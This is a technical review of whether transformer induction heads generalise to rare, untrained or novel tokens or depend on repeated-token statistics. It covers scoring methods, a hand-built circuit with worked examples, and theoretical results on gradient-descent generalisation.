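# Whether induction heads generalise to unseen tokens or depend on repeated-token statistics

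## The question and the terms it needs

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues repeated patterns. When a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, the head raises the model's probability that B comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), after analysing small models of one and two layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that these heads account for most of a model's in-context learning, meaning its ability to predict better as it receives more text. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

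The rule "if B came after A before, expect B after A again" mentions no particular word, so in principle it works for any A and B. A trained model, though, learns the rule from particular tokens, in text that repeats itself to a particular degree. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) treat induction heads as a canonical case of reverse-engineering a language model. They write that the heads do not rely merely on memorised statistics about which token tends to follow which. But the heads find the earlier match by similarity "based on learned representations", and what a model learns about a token depends on how often the token appeared in training.

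Does the behaviour that induction heads learn extend to tokens and sequences that training never covered, or does it depend on the statistics of repeated tokens? The answer depends on what "unseen" and "repeated-token statistics" mean, and each has several meanings. Distinguishing them requires some background on how induction heads work.

### Tokens, vectors and attention heads

A language model receives text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. A separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, and on a smaller body of text. The fixed list of possible tokens is the vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports that GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries and Llama 3's has 128,256. Small differences in text make separate tokens.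 For example, "National" at the start of a line and "National" after a space are two entries, and the model has to learn that they are related.

Each token enters the model as a vector called its embedding, which is adjusted during training. The model also has an output vector for each token, called its unembedding. The dot product of a token's unembedding with the model's final internal state gives the token a raw score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Some models have "tied" embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

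The residual stream runs from the embedding to the unembedding and is a running sum with one vector for each position in the text. Each vector starts as the embedding of the token at its position, and every layer adds something to it. The shortest route through the model skips the layers and goes directly from embedding to unembedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that this direct path depends only on the current token, so it can represent at most a table of which token tends to follow which. Their example is "Obama" after "Barack". This is the simplest form of in-weights learning, in which the prediction comes from associations stored in the parameters, regardless of the rest of the text.

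Moving information from one position to another is the work of attention heads, several of which operate side by side in each attention layer. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head at that position distributes a total weight of one over the positions up to and including its own, and then adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

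The query-key part, $W_Q^{T} W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the value-output part, $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these parts are separate, so one can record the attention weights on one run, freeze them, and study only what the head writes.

In an induction head, the query-key part finds the earlier occurrence of the current token (matching), and the value-output part promotes the token that came after it (copying). Suppose a tokenizer splits the surname Dursley into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name appears a second time, the head at "urs" attends to the "ley" of the first occurrence and raises the logit of "ley". It can find that position because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has recorded at each position which token came just before it.

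Matching and copying can also fail separately, which is important for unfamiliar tokens. Matching requires A's vector to be distinguishable from the other vectors in the text, while copying requires the head to use B's vector to raise B's own logit.

### A definition by behaviour, and its two scores

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads by their mechanism, which they could trace through the weights of a two-layer model. This tracing is much harder in larger models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that induction would predict next (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's logit (copying). *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, warns against treating the two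 definitions as interchangeable. Passing the behavioural test does not show which mechanism a head deep inside a large model uses.

For prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, "excluding the most common and the least common", repeat the sequence four times, put a start-of-sequence token in front and record where the head attends. Their wording of the target position is muddled in places, and a later correction did not remove all of the muddle. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give a clean formula for a sequence $r_1 \dots r_s$ shown twice (the second showing stops one token short):

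$$\text{PrefixMatching} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

Position $s+i$ holds the second occurrence of $r_i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed $r_i$ the first time. The score is therefore the average share of attention the head puts on that token, and a perfect head scores 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores from 0.869 to 0.978 for strong heads across eight small open models. A random head would score about 0.011.

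Olsson and colleagues compute the copying score in the 2022 recipe on a sequence of 25 random tokens that does not repeat. They take what the head adds to the residual stream, convert it into effects on the logits with the unembedding, subtract the mean and keep only the increases. They then calculate the share of the total increase across the tokens in the sample that goes to the token the head is attending to, and rescale it to run from −1 to 1. Both scores are averages over ten such sequences.

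Later work uses the same idea but changes the details. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) computes its copying score from the eigenvalues of the head's value-output circuit, which summarise whether the weights map tokens onto themselves. Elhage and colleagues, who introduced this measure, concede that it detects copying "on average", because a head whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to.

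Cut-offs vary too. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts any head with an induction score above 0.3. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head to exceed the 95th percentile on both scores, which leaves seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a percentile cut-off, about 51 of those heads always pass on each score, whatever their scores are, so the count of seven does not measure the same thing as a count above a fixed threshold. Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum, with a subset of heads far above chance.

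A model that repeats random tokens better does not necessarily have more induction heads. The 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* have an added module that copies explicitly. They repeat random sequences better than ordinary models do, but at a sequence length of 128 they have 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

Tests for induction heads use random tokens because other heads can look like induction heads in ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in one-layer models copy earlier tokens, but only to places where those tokens would plausibly fit. On "Barack Obama … Barack", such a head and an induction head both predict "Obama". In a random sequence, no token fits more plausibly than another, so repetition is the only cue left.

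A drawback of testing on random tokens, according to *Some common confusion about induction heads*, is that some heads may do richer things with natural text and fall back on induction only when they have nothing else to use. The post notes that four heads in GPT-2 small rank in the top tenth on both scores but play two quite different roles when the model processes real sentences. It also mentions heads in the same model that depend heavily on distant context and score low. A high score is therefore good evidence that a head can do induction on sequences like the ones in the test, but weaker evidence about what the head does elsewhere.

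Olsson and colleagues conclude from the definition that induction heads do not memorise a fixed table of token statistics, and that the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are". They then qualify this, writing that the heads can "in some sense" work out of distribution, that is, on input unlike the training data, as long as the early part of the context is representative of the later part. In a footnote, they add that the heads "largely decouple A and B", though some may specialise in certain kinds of A or B.

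The footnote is the more exact statement. Decoupling A from B means that the head needs no stored fact about B following A. It could still depend on stored facts about A and B individually, such as a good vector for each token.

### What "unseen" can mean

A novel pairing consists of well-trained tokens in an order that the training text rarely or never contained, such as "lamp" followed by "verdict". The training text therefore gives the model no basis for predicting the second token from the first.

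A rare token is one that appeared so seldom in training that its vectors are poor. Such tokens exist because the tokenizer and the model are often trained on different text, so a string may be common enough in the tokenizer's data to enter the vocabulary but almost absent from the model's. Usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary are a known case. Land and Bartolo searched a range of open models for such tokens. They count a token as confirmed if the model gives it less than 1% probability even on repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely, and they typically confirm between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Rarity is a matter of degree, though. In the public training data of the open model OLMo, token counts span ten orders of magnitude.

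An untrained token is one that never occurred in training or whose embedding an experimenter has replaced with a random vector. Land and Bartolo likewise reserve "untrained" for tokens with no occurrences and call the wider group "under-trained". *Dual Process Learning* (2024) uses the replacement method to define structural in-context learning, which a model shows if it completes a task in the prompt regardless of what the replaced embeddings contain. The paper also treats rare tokens as intermediate between fully trained tokens and random ones, so a model that can handle random vectors should also do better on rare tokens.

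The two ways of getting an untrained token are not quite equivalent. A token that never occurred in training keeps its small initial embedding, unless the developers use weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), which shrinks it further. A random replacement can be as long as any normal embedding and easy to tell apart from the rest. On the output side, every training step updates all the unembeddings, as Land and Bartolo explain, and those of tokens that are never the right answer drift together in a direction that makes their logits very low. A model can thus learn thoroughly not to produce a token while learning nothing about it as input. If induction fails on such a token, the reason may be its low logit, even though the matching works.

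### What "repeated-token statistics" can mean

One meaning of "repeated-token statistics" is the amount of repetition in the training text, which determines how much a model gains by learning induction. Şahin and colleagues measured it on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They marked every position where the current token and the one before it had occurred as a pair earlier in the same context, so that copying an earlier continuation would correctly predict the current token. Of 41.7 billion training tokens, 13.2 billion, or 31.7%, were at such positions. This count is somewhat generous, because the first token of the pair may have been followed by other tokens in between, and a head would then have to choose among them. The share rises to 52.5% under a looser criterion that also accepts pairs of tokens with similar embeddings.

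The phrase can also refer to how often an individual token, A or B, appears in the training data. This count can vary enormously while the overall amount of repetition stays the same. For example, a corpus could be full of repeated phrases and still contain some token only twice.

Repetition can also mean the exact return of A in the prompt, which triggers the head. Every induction head depends on this, because without an earlier A there is nothing to match. Elhage and colleagues observed that the head then attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. Under the literal rule, the two tokens must be identical, so "National" with and without a leading space would not count as a repetition, although it looks like one to a reader. A real head may still treat the two as a match, because their embeddings are close (a cosine similarity of 0.84 in the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues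 trained).

Once these meanings are separated, the two possibilities in the question conflict much less than they seem to. A head might need a lot of repetition in the training text to form, then apply its rule to tokens that hardly appeared in training. A head could also form easily but work only on tokens with well-trained vectors. Evidence that repetition in the data helps induction heads form therefore does not show that the finished heads generalise badly.

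### What repeated random tokens test

Elhage and colleagues call totally random repeated patterns "likely the hardest test one can give" an induction head, because normal statistics about which token follows which don't help. It is a severe test of whether the head has just memorised word pairs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and a large corpus will contain some strange ones, so a given random pair may have occurred in it. A given random run of three tokens is much less likely to have occurred, because there are 125 trillion possible runs and 41.7 billion tokens of text can contain at most about one in three thousand of them. A model that predicts tokens correctly the second time a random sequence appears is therefore almost certainly not recalling that sequence from training.

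However, every token in the test comes from the vocabulary, and most of the vocabulary is well trained. The original recipe also leaves out the least common tokens on purpose. Versions that draw uniformly from the whole vocabulary include rare tokens more often than ordinary text does, but these tokens have little effect on the average score. If 1% of the vocabulary were severely under-trained, which is the upper end of Land and Bartolo's usual range, about one 25-token sequence in five would contain such a token. A head whose matching failed on every one of them would lose roughly a hundredth of its score, so it could still score 0.97.

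Repeated random tokens therefore test little beyond novel pairings. A harder test keeps the repetition but removes what the model knows about the tokens. Three explanations of a head's success that look alike on ordinary text predict different results on this test. The table shows what each predicts when A returns and B is the right answer. A single model can contain more than one of these mechanisms, since the direct path supplies its word pairs whatever the induction heads do.

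| | Novel pairing | Rare token | Untrained token |
|---|---|---|---|
| General copying rule | Completes the pattern | Completes it about as well as with common tokens | Completes it, if the token's vector is distinguishable and the unembedding does not block the output |
| Rule tied to trained embeddings | Completes the pattern | Does worse the rarer the token | Fails or stays near chance |
| Memorised table of word pairs | Gains nothing from the repetition | Gains nothing; right only where the token had a habitual successor in training | Gains nothing |

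## The hand-built induction circuit and why it works for any token

We can show that a transformer can carry out a general copying rule by writing down weights that do so. Two attention heads in successive layers are enough. Building the circuit by hand also shows what properties a token, including an unfamiliar one, must have for the rule to work on it.

### The two heads, step by step

Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$ and $e(t_i)$ for its embedding. The formulas below leave out any information about the position itself.

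The previous-token head sits in the first layer and attends by position alone. From position $i$ it puts all its weight on position $i-1$, whatever token stands there. It copies that token's embedding into position $i$, after a matrix $P$ has moved the copy into a part of the residual stream that the original embeddings do not use:

$$x_i = e(t_i) + P\,e(t_{i-1})$$

If the head added the predecessor's embedding without moving it, "A B" and "B A" would both leave $e(A)+e(B)$ at their second position, and the next layer could not tell which token came first. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings in wide models use a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, so there is usually room for the copy. A simple choice of $P$ is a random matrix, as in *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023). Multiplying a vector by a large random matrix gives a vector of about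 the same length and nearly at right angles to the original.

The induction head sits in the second layer. It takes its query from the current token and its keys from the copied predecessors, and its matching matrix compares the two. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys. With the matching matrix set to $\beta P^{T}$, which undoes the move into the separate subspace, the score and the attention are

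$$s_{ij} = \beta\, e(t_i)^{T} e(t_{j-1}), \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(s_{ij})$$

Raising the matching strength $\beta$ concentrates attention on the best match. The score at position $j$ depends on the token *before* $j$, so when A returns, the position after the earlier A, which holds B, gets the high score.

The head's value-output matrix reads the embedding of the token at the attended position and passes it on unchanged. Writing $u(v)$ for the unembedding of token $v$ and $\gamma$ for the copying strength, the head adds this much to the logit of $v$:

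$$\ell_i(v) = \gamma \sum_j A_{ij}\; u(v)^{T} e(t_j)$$

### What has to hold for "any token"

No term in these formulas depends on whether B usually follows A. If the embeddings of different tokens are orthogonal, the score depends only on whether two tokens are the same. If we then consistently replace each token in a prompt with another, the prediction changes in the same way. The circuit therefore handles novel pairings without modification.

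This conclusion depends on the embeddings being nearly orthogonal, the matching matrix acting like the identity once the copy has been moved back, and the copying matrix acting like the identity from embeddings to unembeddings.

Embeddings cannot all be exactly orthogonal, because a $d$-dimensional space holds at most $d$ mutually orthogonal vectors and a vocabulary is usually much larger. But random vectors are nearly orthogonal. Bietti and colleagues note that two random unit vectors typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.09 for the 128 dimensions in most of their experiments and 0.03 for 1,024. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) sets the overlap between different tokens to zero, a simplification it describes as common in theoretical work. Training, however, brings the embeddings of related tokens closer together than random vectors would be.

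The matching matrix cannot be a full identity either. A head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, far fewer than the residual stream, so it compares projections of the embeddings. A random projection to 64 dimensions would still separate most tokens, because two different tokens would typically overlap by only about one eighth.

A more important issue is whether the matrices make a general comparison or store a list of tokens. Bietti and colleagues write them as lists. Slightly simplified, their matrices are

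$$W_{\text{match}} = \sum_{k \in Q} e(k)\,\big(P e(k)\big)^{T}, \qquad W_{\text{copy}} = \sum_{k} u(k)\, e(k)^{T}$$

Each term stores one token. $Q$ is the set of triggers, the tokens whose successor changes from one sequence to the next in the artificial data. If the lists contain every token in the vocabulary, the circuit works for all of them. If a token is missing from one of the lists, whether the circuit still works for it depends on which list.

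Suppose all the embeddings are random unit vectors, and A is missing from a matching list of $N$ tokens. A still overlaps slightly with every stored token. Its score against itself is the sum of the squares of these overlaps, which can't cancel, so it averages $N/d$. A stored token averages $1 + (N-1)/d$. With the 65 characters and 128 dimensions of Bietti and colleagues' data, the missing token scores 0.51 and a stored one 1.5. With 50,000 stored tokens and 1,000 dimensions, the scores are 50 and about 51, so a long enough list is practically an identity matrix. A short list still separates stored tokens from missing ones. With only two stored triggers in 128 dimensions, a missing token scores 0.016. This is consistent with what Bietti and colleagues saw in a small trained transformer, where the head responded only to the triggers when they were a fixed set, but to any repeated token when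 the triggers varied.

Copying behaves differently from matching because it has to connect two vectors that may have nothing in common, whereas matching compares an embedding with another copy of itself. If B is missing from the copying list, the head's contribution to B's logit is a sum of products, each multiplying an overlap between two unembeddings by an unrelated overlap between two embeddings. These products are as often negative as positive, so the head adds nothing to B's logit on average, however long the list is. The hand-built circuit can therefore recognise a new A more easily than it can output a new B, unless the model ties its embeddings and unembeddings, which makes $u(B)$ and $e(B)$ the same vector.

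### A worked example

This example uses the prompt C A B D A, unit embeddings and a matching strength of 5. The current token is the second A, and the correct next token is B. The first position has no predecessor, so the previous-token head writes nothing there and that position's score is 0.

With orthogonal embeddings, the score is 5 at B's position and 0 at the other four. Since $e^5 \approx 148.4$, the share of attention on B is $148.4/(148.4+4) \approx 0.97$.

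Now suppose every pair of different tokens has a cosine of 0.78, a value from work on pretrained language models (see "Random, rare and untrained tokens in pretrained language models"). The score at B's position is still 5, but the positions whose predecessor is C, B or D now score $5 \times 0.78 = 3.9$. Since $e^{3.9} \approx 49.4$, B's share falls to $148.4/(148.4 + 3 \times 49.4 + 1) \approx 0.50$.

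| Position | Token | Token before it | Attention, orthogonal embeddings | Attention, all cosines 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | none | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 2 | A | C | 0.007 | 0.166 |
| 3 | B | A | 0.974 | 0.499 |
| 4 | D | B | 0.007 | 0.166 |
| 5 | A | D | 0.007 | 0.166 |

The output degrades more than the attention does. The scores here assume that the unembeddings equal the embeddings, and they count only what the head writes. With orthogonal embeddings and a copying strength of 1, the head gives B a score of 0.974 and A, which appears at two positions, a score of 0.013. With cosines of 0.78, attention to one token also raises the scores of the others, and the scores are 0.890 for B, 0.853 for A, 0.817 for D and 0.781 for C. B still scores highest, but its lead over A shrinks from 0.96 to 0.04. If these four tokens were the whole vocabulary and the copying strength were 5, B's probability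 would drop from 98% to 32%, compared with 25% for uniform guessing.

A learned projection could restore the separation. Unit vectors that all have a cosine of 0.78 with one another each consist of a shared part, with squared length 0.78, and an individual part, with squared length 0.22, and the individual parts are orthogonal to each other. The shared part adds equally to the scores of the right position and the three main competing positions. Softmax responds only to differences between scores, so the effective matching strength is $5 \times 0.22 = 1.1$. A matching matrix that removes the shared part and multiplies the rest by $1/0.22$, or about 4.5, brings the scores back to 5 and 0, and the attention on B back to 0.97. Without the multiplication, the attention on B would stay at 0.43. The same correction works on the copying side.

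Induction can therefore still work when the average cosine is high, because training can compensate for it. Whether the compensation extends to an unfamiliar token depends on that token's vector. If two untrained tokens had the usual shared part but a cosine of 0.99 with each other, the corrected matrix would separate them by only about 0.23, compared with 5 for ordinary tokens.

Longer prompts also require a higher matching strength. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens with orthogonal embeddings, a matching strength of 5 would put only 13% of the attention on B, because the small shares on the other 999 tokens add up. A strength of about 10.4 would restore the 97%. The required strength grows with the logarithm of the prompt length, so a model can reach it by scaling up its weights. Bietti and colleagues point out that rescaling also sharpens the attention in their construction.

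### When the current token has had two different successors

Even with perfect embeddings, the rule gives no clear answer if A has occurred twice with different successors. In the prompt X A B Y A C X A, the last A matches two earlier ones, and the circuit with a matching strength of 5 puts 0.49 of its attention on each of B and C. Matching on a single token amounts to counting what has followed A in the prompt so far, so if B had followed A three times and C once, B would get about three quarters of the attention.

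Matching a longer prefix solves this problem. The last two tokens are "X A", and that pair has occurred only once before, followed by B. The first layer needs a second head that copies the token two places back, so that the induction head can compare pairs. Elhage and colleagues report that some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably for this purpose.

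*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any prefix length $n$, some two-layer transformer can copy a whole string with an error probability below the probability that a run of $n$ tokens occurs twice in the string. For random strings of length $L$ over $D$ symbols, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2/D^n$. For 300 random letters from an alphabet of 26, this bound is 0.20 with four-letter prefixes and 0.008 with five-letter prefixes.

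Their construction also shows that near-orthogonal embeddings are sufficient but not necessary for induction. Its width grows only with $n \log D$, and $D$ vectors in so few dimensions have to overlap considerably. The circuit still works because the codes are distinct and the attention is sharp enough to pick out an exact match.

The authors then trained transformers of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. On test strings that contained a repeated run of letters, copying broke down once the run was too long, as expected if the models find their place by looking up a limited prefix.

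In an earlier experiment that shows a sharper contrast, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, 2023) trained six-layer transformers to copy strings and tested them on strings longer than any in training. In one version, each string drew its tokens from an alphabet of 100 and used no token twice. Models trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly (median over 20 training runs). In the other version, the strings used only two symbols, and the models failed on longer strings.

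Zhou and colleagues explain the difference with a small programming language for operations that transformers can learn easily. There, copying unique tokens takes a single call to an induction function. The function uses the first earlier occurrence of the current token, which causes no error when there is only one. With only two symbols, most matches point to the wrong place. The model would have to track its exact position instead, which the language does not allow.

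The size of the alphabet matters at least as much as repetition, so their result may not mean that repeated tokens defeat induction in general. Jelassi and colleagues' bound implies that keeping the risk of a repeated run in a 50-token string below 1% takes prefixes of 18 tokens with two symbols, but only four tokens with 26 letters. Their transformers learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters, even though any string of more than 26 must reuse some letters, and accuracy declined only gradually on strings longer than 50. The two studies encoded position differently, so the comparison is not exact.

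Neither study tests unfamiliar tokens. An alphabet of 100 has 9,900 ordered pairs of different tokens, and training on random strings covers all of them many times. The success of Zhou and colleagues' models suggests that they learned a rule that extends to longer strings of well-trained tokens.

### Soft matching

Requiring an exact match of a long prefix creates the opposite problem, because longer prefixes have occurred less often. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows that the two-layer circuit can avoid choosing between short and long prefixes. The paper's circuit has $k$ heads in the first layer, which copy the tokens one to $k$ places back. The induction head compares the last $k$ tokens of the prompt with the $k$ tokens before each earlier position and adds up the strengths $\beta_r$ of the places where they match.

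Let $M$ be a set of agreeing places, $N_M$ the number of earlier positions that agree in exactly those places, and $N_M(m)$ the number of those positions that hold the token $m$. With $\beta_M$ for the sum of the strengths in $M$ and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the circuit gives $m$ the probability

$$p(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M}$$

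The terms with $\kappa$ appear only if the prompt begins with a start-of-sequence token. The head can always put some attention on that token, which gives every next token a small, equal share of the probability, including tokens that have not yet followed the current context.

In the prompt X A B Y A C X A, with $k=2$ and no start token, both tokens before B match the final X A, one of the two before C matches, and four other positions have no matches. With both strengths at 5, B gets a probability of 0.993, close to what a strict two-token match would give. With both at 1, B gets 0.52, C gets 0.19, and the rest goes to the tokens at the other four positions. Very high strengths reduce the formula to counting exact matches, and strengths of zero reduce it to counting how often each token occurs in the prompt. If the exact prefix has never occurred, the partial matches determine the prediction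 without a separate rule. Statisticians built the same behaviour into older language models by mixing predictions from long and short prefixes, but the circuit also accepts matches with a gap in the middle.

The 0.50 in the worked example can be explained by overlapping embeddings, which reduced the effective matching strength from 5 to 1.1. This reduction helps when a less confident prediction is warranted, but hurts when the prompt does repeat.

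D'Angelo and colleagues tested the formula on artificial sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens. Each token depends on the previous two, and the rules are redrawn for each sequence. They compared the hand-built circuit with two kinds of trained transformer, a simplified one that gives each token its own coordinate and an ordinary two-layer one with learned embeddings.

When the rules for different prefixes were unrelated, exact counting did badly on short sequences. The trained models came close to the best possible predictions. They used soft matching if there was no start token and the extra equal shares if there was one. In a second task, prefixes that ended in the same token tended to have similar successors, so partial matches were informative. The hand-built circuit, with only its two strengths trained, did as well as the fully trained models on this task, and all of them beat the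 standard method of adding a constant to every count.

The attention patterns also support the explanation. In the second task, all the models copied the tokens one and two places back in the first layer, then spread attention over full and partial matches in the second. The learned weights favoured a match on the most recent token over a match on the one before it, as the task's design would suggest, although the authors have no proof that this is optimal.

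Theory and training agree partly because of how one model was initialised. In the simplified model trained without a start token, the first layer started as copying heads, so training had to find only the second half of the circuit. The authors limit their guarantees to the simplified architecture and artificial data. Because the rules change with every sequence, the models did have to learn from the prompt which token follows which. But all five tokens appeared constantly in training, so the experiment does not show how soft matching works for a token whose embedding the model has never learned.

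## What has been proved about circuits found by gradient descent

The hand-built circuit shows that a transformer can carry out the general copying rule, but not that training will produce it. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one in the direction that lowers the loss (the error on the training data). Many different sets of weights reach the same low loss. For example, a model that stores three separate facts ("copy A", "copy B" and "copy C") fits a training set of those three tokens just as well as a model that copies any token. The two models differ only on tokens outside the training set, which the training loss does not measure. Whether training produces one or the other depends on the starting weights, the architecture and the data.

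Researchers have proved whether circuits learned by gradient descent generalise in several settings, all far simpler than a language model. Some proofs cover tokens that the model never saw or never had to output during training, while others cover familiar tokens in unfamiliar positions. A model can generalise in one of these ways without generalising in the other.

### Copying a token that never appeared in training

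In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2024), Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues study one of the simplest possible copying tasks, in which the model receives a single token and must output the same token. The model is trained on A, B and C, then tested on D, which has an embedding but never appears in the training data. The model doesn't have to find an earlier occurrence of the token, so the task isolates the copying half of induction.

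Their model is a single attention layer with tied embeddings. Since the input has only one token, every head puts all its attention there, and the logit of token $v$ after input $x$ is $e(v)^{T} W e(x)$, where $W$ is the sum of the heads' value-output matrices. Training on "A gives A" raises $e(A)^{T} W e(A)$ by adding a multiple of $e(A)\,e(A)^{T}$ to $W$. Leaving out the part of the update that lowers wrong answers, the early change in $W$ and its effect on D are roughly

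$$\Delta W \approx c \sum_{k \in \{A,B,C\}} e(k)\,e(k)^{T}, \qquad e(D)^{T}\,\Delta W\, e(D) \approx c \sum_{k} \big(e(k)^{T} e(D)\big)^2$$

With random unit embeddings in 1,000 dimensions, each squared overlap averages 0.001. The update therefore raises a training token's logit by about $c$ and D's by only $0.003c$.

The theorem assumes learning rates at which the training loss falls at a bounded rate. Under this assumption, the rate at which the loss on D falls at the start of training goes to zero as the embedding dimension grows. Wider models are worse at this task, and the paper's experiments show the same trend.

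The repair by Boix-Adserà and colleagues adds one trainable number $b$ to each head, replacing the value-output matrix $W_O W_V$ with $W_O W_V + bI$. All tokens share $b$, so when training on A raises it, the logits for copying A and D rise equally, since $e(A)^{T} I\, e(A)$ and $e(D)^{T} I\, e(D)$ both equal 1. They prove that, with suitable learning rates, the loss on D now falls at a rate that does not vanish as the dimension grows. In longer inputs, the added term copies whatever the head attends to, whereas an ordinary skip connection would pass on only the current token. The repair relies on the tied embeddings, which would also let the hand-built circuit output a new B.

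The failure theorem shows that gradient descent does not generalise copying from a few tokens to a new one, but it does not show that a model trained on a large vocabulary will fail. It describes only the first moments of training, so it does not rule out that D improves later. It also lets the embedding dimension grow while the training data stay fixed, whereas language models have vocabularies much larger than their embedding dimension. With such a large vocabulary and random embeddings, the sum over stored tokens is nearly a multiple of the identity, as with a long matching list in the hand-built circuit, so a missing token scores almost as high as a stored one.

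The failure comes from having to output the new token. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also study tasks where the answer is a number, such as +1 for two identical symbols and −1 for two different ones. For these they prove that a one-layer transformer does generalise to unseen symbols, with an error of at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

with probability close to $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $C$ is a constant, and $\rho$ measures diversity as one over the probability that an example uses the most common symbol. If each example draws two symbols evenly from 1,000, $\rho$ is 500, and using four times as many symbols halves the second term. Fully connected networks without attention fail on the same tasks however much data they get.

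This fits the asymmetry in the hand-built circuit, which recognises a new A more easily than it outputs a new B. However, the proof covers an infinitely wide model in which only the last layer is trained and the rest stays at its random starting values. It shows that random attention layers already carry enough information to tell which symbols are the same, but not that training builds a matching head.

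The same paper also reports a test of identity terms in a real language model, GPT-2, trained from scratch on Wikipedia text. Each head got two extra numbers, one for matching and one for copying, which added 288 parameters to 117 million. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. Because the test used ordinary text, it gives little evidence about unseen tokens. Some heads in the standard pretrained GPT-2 already have weight matrices with strong diagonals, which is more relevant here because it suggests that normal training can move part of the way towards an identity without the added terms.

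In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the repair in ten-layer transformers that solve logic problems. With enough different symbols in training, an added copying head let the models handle one unseen symbol, but they failed when every symbol was unseen. They failed partly because training had made the unembeddings of unseen tokens nearly identical, and they generalised when the researchers froze or regularly reset the embeddings. The copying theorem cannot reveal this problem because its test has only one new token, so there is no other new token to confuse it with.

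### Recalling a word that was never an answer

A fuller version of induction requires the model to find the answer in a longer text. *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) studies sentences that contain a trigger word followed by an output word, and end with the same trigger. The model has to predict the output word. Training uses a small set of output words, and the test puts a word from outside that set after the trigger.

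Two layers would normally be necessary, but here the input at each position already includes a vector for the previous word, so one layer is enough. The embeddings are frozen and exactly orthonormal. In what the authors call the reparameterised model, the copying matrix is fixed at the identity and the query-key matrix has the form

$$W = \sum_{q} \lambda_q\, E(q)\,\tilde{E}(q)^{T}$$

where $E(q)$ is the embedding of trigger $q$ and $\tilde{E}(q)$ is its vector as a previous word. Training can change only the strengths $\lambda_q$.

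For this model they prove that the probability of an unseen output word approaches 1. With one trigger, a vocabulary of $N$ words, a learning rate of $\eta$ and gradient steps of fixed size, the probability after $t$ steps is at least

$$\frac{e^{\eta t}}{e^{\eta t} + N - 1}$$

With 60 words and a learning rate of 0.1, it passes one half after 41 steps. In a noisy version of the task, where a generic word replaces the right answer with probability $\alpha$, the trained model correctly gives an unseen output word a probability close to $1-\alpha$. But the guarantee follows from the imposed form, in which the identity copies every word before training starts and the model only has to learn how strongly to attend.

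Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang then compared 13 models that differed in their type of attention, the input to their feed-forward layer and how much of the ideal form they kept. The vocabulary had 60 words, including 5 triggers and 4 output words. The table gives the results for the task without noise.

| What training could change | Models | Reached zero training loss | Generalised to unseen output words |
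|---|---|---|---|
| All the weight matrices freely | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| The query-key matrix freely, the rest kept to the ideal form | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the strengths within the ideal form | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Low training loss therefore did not predict generalisation. Four ordinary models solved the training task perfectly but failed the test, and their loss on unseen output words grew during training. Two constrained models generalised, although their loss did not reach zero because softmax attention limited the size of their logits.

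The design of the task helps explain this. All the filler in a sentence came from the 51 words that were neither triggers nor output words, so each sentence contained exactly one of the four output words. A model could reach zero loss by predicting whichever of the four was present, without using the trigger. The model had also seen the test words in training, but only as filler and never as the right answer, so training had steadily pushed down their logits.

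The table is strong evidence that gradient descent converges to an easier solution when one exists. It is weaker evidence about language models, because most of the vocabulary appears as an answer at some point in their training text. The experiment also can't show what happens to a token with a poorly trained embedding, because every word has a perfect frozen one.

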